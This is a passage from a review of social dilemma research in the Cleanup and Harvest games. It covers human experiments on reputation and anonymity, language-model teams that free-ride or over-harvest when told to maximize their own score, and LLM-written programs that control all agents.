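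A group could instead make membership valuable enough that selfish agents want to join. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to join a federation whose members share what they have learned and move towards a common policy. They report that agents that stayed out earned less, whereas in the earlier reward-exchange example a harvester could earn more by staying outside the agreement. The difference may be that agents outside the federation missed out on help with learning, while an outsider in Cleanup can still eat the apples that the members' cleaning provides.

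## People and language models in the same games

Most of the agents described so far started with no knowledge of the games and learned them from rewards over millions of steps. People and language models start with far more. A person can work out during a short tutorial that a dirty river means fewer apples, and a language model can read the rules. If they still free-ride or over-harvest, poor exploration is unlikely to be the main reason. People are also a harder test of the proposed remedies, because researchers cannot set a person's aversion to inequality before the game starts.

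### People in Cleanup

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* describes an experiment in which 120 people, mostly in their early twenties, played Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes. Participants received £15 plus half a penny for each point they scored. They could fine one another, giving up 4 of their own points to take 40 from the target.

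The researchers compared two conditions, and every group played seven episodes in each:

- **Identifiable:** each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned.
- **Anonymous:** the other players all looked the same, and each person saw only their own bar.

Groups cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. The table also includes learning agents, described below, that the researchers built to model this effect.

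| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return (group total) | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning (group total) | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Anonymity had a statistically clear effect on people, and practice cannot explain it because half the groups played the anonymous condition first. Anonymous groups still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much, while selfish agents in SocialJax earned nothing. The researchers' claim that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is therefore too strong.

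People had an easier start than those agents because their episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard, and waste did not slow apple growth until it covered 30% of the river. They therefore never faced the start-up problem, and the experiment tests only whether people keep a working system going. The groups did not improve significantly from the first episode of a condition to the last, which suggests that people understood the game from the tutorials.

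The researchers also measured how groups divided the work, using a turn-taking score that is 0 if one person makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five go in strict rotation. The paper concludes that people took turns instead of dividing the river into territories. However, the human groups scored 0.58 and 0.62, and five people going to the river in random order would score about 0.59. People shared the cleaning, but there is little sign that they followed a regular order. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, which is closer to strict rotation.

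### The dilemma measured on people

To draw a Schelling diagram for people, the researchers counted a player as a cooperator in any episode where they cleaned for at least 76 steps. The table shows the average number of apples a player ate at the two ends of the diagram:

| | The other four cooperate | The other four defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 372 | 150 |
| Player defects | 466 | 110 |

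A player who defected among cooperators ate about 25% more apples than one who cooperated, so players had a reason to defect out of greed. They had no reason to defect out of fear, because a lone cooperator ate more than a player in a group where everyone defected. Other studies found the same pattern with trained agents and language models, and the researchers read the 2018 diagram for Cleanup as showing greed too.

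The cut-off makes the two types look more different than they were. Identifiable players cleaned for about 79 steps on average and anonymous players for about 67, so many "defectors" did nearly as much work as the "cooperators". Nobody assigned these roles, so players who cleaned a lot may also have differed in other ways, such as skill.

Another analysis avoids the cut-off. Within a group, a person ate 0.97 fewer apples for each step they cleaned above the group's average. Between groups, each extra step of cleaning per person went with 3.69 more apples per person. If one of the five people cleans for ten extra steps, the group's average rises by two steps, which adds about 7.4 apples for everyone. The cleaner is now eight steps further above the average, which takes away about 7.8 apples and leaves a net loss of about 0.4. The other four each gain about 9.3 apples, because they are now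 two steps further below the average.

These are correlations, so they may not show what would happen if someone cleaned more. But they suggest that cleaning required only a small net sacrifice in this version, which may be one reason anonymous groups did not collapse.

### Reputation or inequity aversion?

The researchers explain the effect of anonymity by a wish for a good reputation. To test the idea, they trained agents with an intrinsic reward that has the same shape as inequity aversion but compares cleaning instead of apples:

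intrinsic reward = −2.7 × max(c̄ − c, 0) − 0.18 × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The weights varied slightly between agents, so these are averages. The agent loses much more reward for cleaning less than the group average than for cleaning more. It loses 5.4 per step when it is 2 units below the average and 0.36 when it is 2 units above.

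This penalty can start earlier than guilt, which cannot start until an agent has eaten an apple. As soon as one agent cleans by accident, the others fall below the average amount of cleaning and have a reason to clean. If nobody cleans, no agent is penalized, so the first cleaning still has to happen by chance.

In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to what agents could observe about one another's cleaning. The agents then cleaned less and earned less, as people did. The model reproduces the direction of the effect much better than its size. Being identifiable raised the agents' return by 78%, compared with 25% for people, although the agents and people played with different game settings.

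According to the researchers, the 2018 model of inequity aversion would predict no effect of anonymity, because its agents respond to how rewards are distributed and not to who receives them. This is correct for those agents, which directly observe everyone's smoothed rewards, but less convincing for people, who could not see what others earned in either condition. An inequity-averse person would have to infer who was ahead from what others did, and the contribution bars make that much easier. Hiding the bars could therefore weaken guilt and envy as well as concern for reputation.

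When players were identifiable, they could also fine a particular free-rider, follow another player's example, or see more easily when the group needed another cleaner. Any of these could have increased cleaning even if players did not care about looking good.

There is some direct evidence that reputation mattered to participants, who rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 on a seven-point scale when identifiable and 1.8 when anonymous. These ratings show that participants noticed being watched, but not that being watched caused them to clean. The researchers acknowledge that other models might fit the same facts.

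Reputation therefore explains the data better than inequity aversion in its 2018 form, but the experiment does not rule out inequity aversion as a human motive. A third condition, in which players see five bars without names, could help separate the two explanations. Players would know how unequal the work was but not who was responsible. If the unnamed bars affected their behavior, that would be evidence against reputation as the only explanation.

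### People harvesting a shared resource

The closest human counterpart to Harvest is an earlier experiment, reported in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), in which groups collected on-screen tokens that grew back. Some groups could communicate, some could pay to punish one another, some could do both and some could do neither.

People paid to punish, but punishment alone did not increase the group's harvest, even before subtracting what it took from their earnings. It helped only when combined with communication. By contrast, punishment alone raised contributions in the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, and fines from an envious agent protected the apples in the 2018 version of Harvest, even though the agents had no way to talk.

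One possible reason is that a fine carries little information. In a public goods game with one decision per round, the person who contributed least can easily guess why others punished them. Someone collecting tokens might have been fined for going too fast, entering the wrong area or taking the last token in a patch. Over thousands of episodes, trained agents can work out which behaviour leads to fines, but people in a short experiment may need someone to tell them.

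*Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* fitted a mathematical model to these experiments, in which groups played six rounds and the rules on talking and punishing changed after the third. The model could track the changes in the resource by adjusting only how much weight people gave to future harvests. This weight is similar to the discount factor of learning agents, but the participants' patience may not have changed. They may instead have changed their expectations about whether others would leave the tokens alone, which would also change the value of waiting.

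People may also over-harvest because they do not understand how the resource grows. In *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, a later experiment of the same kind, the researchers did not tell participants the growth rule. With language models, researchers can remove this explanation by stating the full rule in the prompt.

### Eight language models, five trials

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues tested eight language models on OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest. Three were closed models, available only through their developers: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. The other five were open models, which anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

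In the main experiments, five copies of the same model form a team and play five trials of up to 400 steps. At every step, each copy receives a text description of its surroundings and replies with an action. The copies can see one another but cannot communicate. The model does not change during play. Each copy keeps notes, and after a trial it rewrites them as a short list of lessons for the next trial.

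Some rules are hidden, and these stay the same for all five trials. In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Dark waste has to become medium, then light, before an agent can clear it. Agents make tools by picking up two parts in the right order, and only seven of the 16 possible orders do anything. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it gives and how fast it grows back.

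The prompts describe the central dilemma to the models. The OpenHarvest prompt states that a patch with no apples left produces nothing for the rest of the trial. The OpenCleanup prompt states that cleaning helps everyone but only the apples an agent eats count towards its own score. Free-riding is therefore compatible with the instructions. The results show how models handle the dilemma when told to maximize their own score, but they are weak evidence of how selfish the models would be without that instruction.

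Each model played only three episodes of each game, each with a different map and set of hidden rules. Agents carry lessons from one trial to the next, so the five trials in an episode are not independent. The models also used different reasoning settings, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran without its reasoning mode. Large differences between teams are worth taking seriously, but the data are too limited to rank the middle models exactly.

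### Fewer cleaners over time

Almost every team did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup, once its agents had found some working tools. After that, several teams' returns gradually declined.

To find out whether agents were sharing the work, Guo and colleagues calculated an "effective number of cleaners":

1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste squares the team cleared. Five equal shares give 5, and one agent clearing everything gives 1. If the shares are 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the number is about 3.6. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was slow to learn the tools.

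A falling number can mean that agents are free-riding, but also that they have found a sensible division of labour. The total amount of cleaning helps to tell these apart:

| Teams | Change from the second trial to the fifth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Cleaning stayed high, and returns held or rose | Specialization |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Cleaning and returns both fell | Free-riding |
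| GLM-5.3-Flash | Cleaning fell slightly, and returns fell | Unclear |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Cleaning rose | Late mastery of the tools |

The agents' notes show how free-riding can spread. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples without ever cleaning, while a teammate cleared 49 squares and ate nothing. The first agent noted that "prioritizing the orchard paid off". This was accurate for that trial, but the apples would stop growing if all five agents did the same. Because agents see only their own scores, they can easily credit a good harvest to their own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that let the apples grow.

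The measure counts only the shot that finally clears a square, so agents that turn dark waste into light waste get no credit. In one GPT-6-Sol team, an agent noted that one teammate lightened the dark waste, another lightened the medium waste and a third cleared what was left. All three were necessary, but the measure counts only the third as a cleaner. Some of the apparent concentration of cleaning may therefore reflect agents specializing in different stages of the work, but this cannot explain why total cleaning and returns fell in four of the teams.

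The language models had an advantage over anonymous people because each agent had its own letter, which let the others track what it did whenever it was in view. This was not enough to keep the cleaning going. No agent could see a full record of who had cleaned, and the prompt gave agents no reason to care what others thought of them.

### Emptying the orchard

In OpenHarvest, no team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. The GPT and open models stripped it early every time, and practice did not make it last longer. The orchard lasted longest with Claude Opus 5.5. After the first trial, one of its agents concluded that it should never take the last three apples in a patch. Most of its agents later stopped holding back because they expected others to take whatever they left.

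Claude Opus 5.5 also had the highest score, but restraint explains only part of its lead. Dividing the average score per agent by the average points per apple gives the approximate number of apples eaten:

| Model | Score per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | about 16 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | about 14 |
| The other six models | 8.3 to 9.3 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 13 to 14 |

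Claude Opus 5.5 ate only about 15% more apples than GPT-6-Sol. The rest of its lead came from picking 72% of its apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52% for GPT-6-Sol and less than half for the others. Most models had learned a similar share of the apple values by the last trial, so they differed mainly in whether they waited for that stage.

The best model was clearly good at waiting for apples to ripen, which requires patience but mostly benefits the agent that waits. For a while, it also left apples unpicked so that more could grow beside them, which benefits everyone, but it didn't keep this up.

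These teams over-harvested even though every agent had read the regrowth rule, so it is less likely that trained agents empty the orchard only because they fail to discover that rule.

### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol in one team with three of the open models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. This is a small test of the exploitation argument, with agents from different developers.

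When different models played OpenCleanup together, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning over the five trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than every single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it did when it played with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

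The paper concludes that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good. In at least one episode, though, Claude's agent had help. It noted that three of the other four agents were lightening or clearing waste and that the fourth never cleaned, but it carried on anyway.

Continuing to clean is not necessarily altruistic. When Cleanup resembles Chicken, an agent that expects nobody else to finish the cleaning may earn more by doing it than by letting the river fill with waste. The experiment shows that Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than it would have among better partners, but not what it would have earned in the same team if it had stopped cleaning.

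In OpenHarvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard as quickly as the weaker models did on their own, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost its advantage, with its score falling to about their level. One of its agents wrote that "apples held back mostly go to others". It still chose ripe apples well but no longer left any to help the patch regrow. Another agent hit a rival once or twice with the time-out beam, which sends the target away for 12 steps, and noted that this did not stop the rival from stripping patches.

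The contrast matches the earlier finding that free-riders do less harm in Cleanup than over-harvesters do in Harvest. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only three episodes of each game, but their direction is expected from the structure of the two games.

### Programs written by a language model

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing every action itself. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego had a model write one Python program to control all ten agents in Cleanup. The program could read the full game state, including areas that ordinary agents cannot see. The model revised the code three times, each time after receiving test results.

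Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs collected 1.79 reward per step when its feedback included only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also included scores for equality, sustainability and peace. A low average reward can mean too few cleaners or too many, and the extra scores help the model distinguish the two. The size of the gain is uncertain because each kind of feedback had only three runs and the results for the two kinds overlapped.

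In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego added a second level. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions that the program-writing model received. It worked towards either the largest total reward or the best result for the worst-off agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the two aims produced these averages:

| Aim | Collective return per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
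|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Best result for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the aim was the largest total, the coding agent favoured fixed roles, in which some agents always cleaned. When the aim was to help the worst-off agent, it added a way of sharing the work in all four runs. In three of them, the agents took turns cleaning over time. Aiming to help the worst-off agent reduced the total by only about 1% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, but by 18%, from 3.12 to 2.57, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them.

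These results show how well a group can do when one program controls all ten agents. No agent can refuse to clean, even when cleaning is against its own interest. In the fixed-role programs, the worst-off agent ended an episode with a score of −211, mainly because this version penalizes cleaning. It would have done better by standing still.

The rota removes this extreme disadvantage but not the temptation to free-ride. An agent that skipped its turn while the other nine kept to theirs would avoid the penalty and have more time to eat. Whether the rota would last depends on how the others responded, an issue that never arises when all the agents share a program. Gallego likewise describes the result as joint optimization, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. He proposes giving agents different programs in future work.
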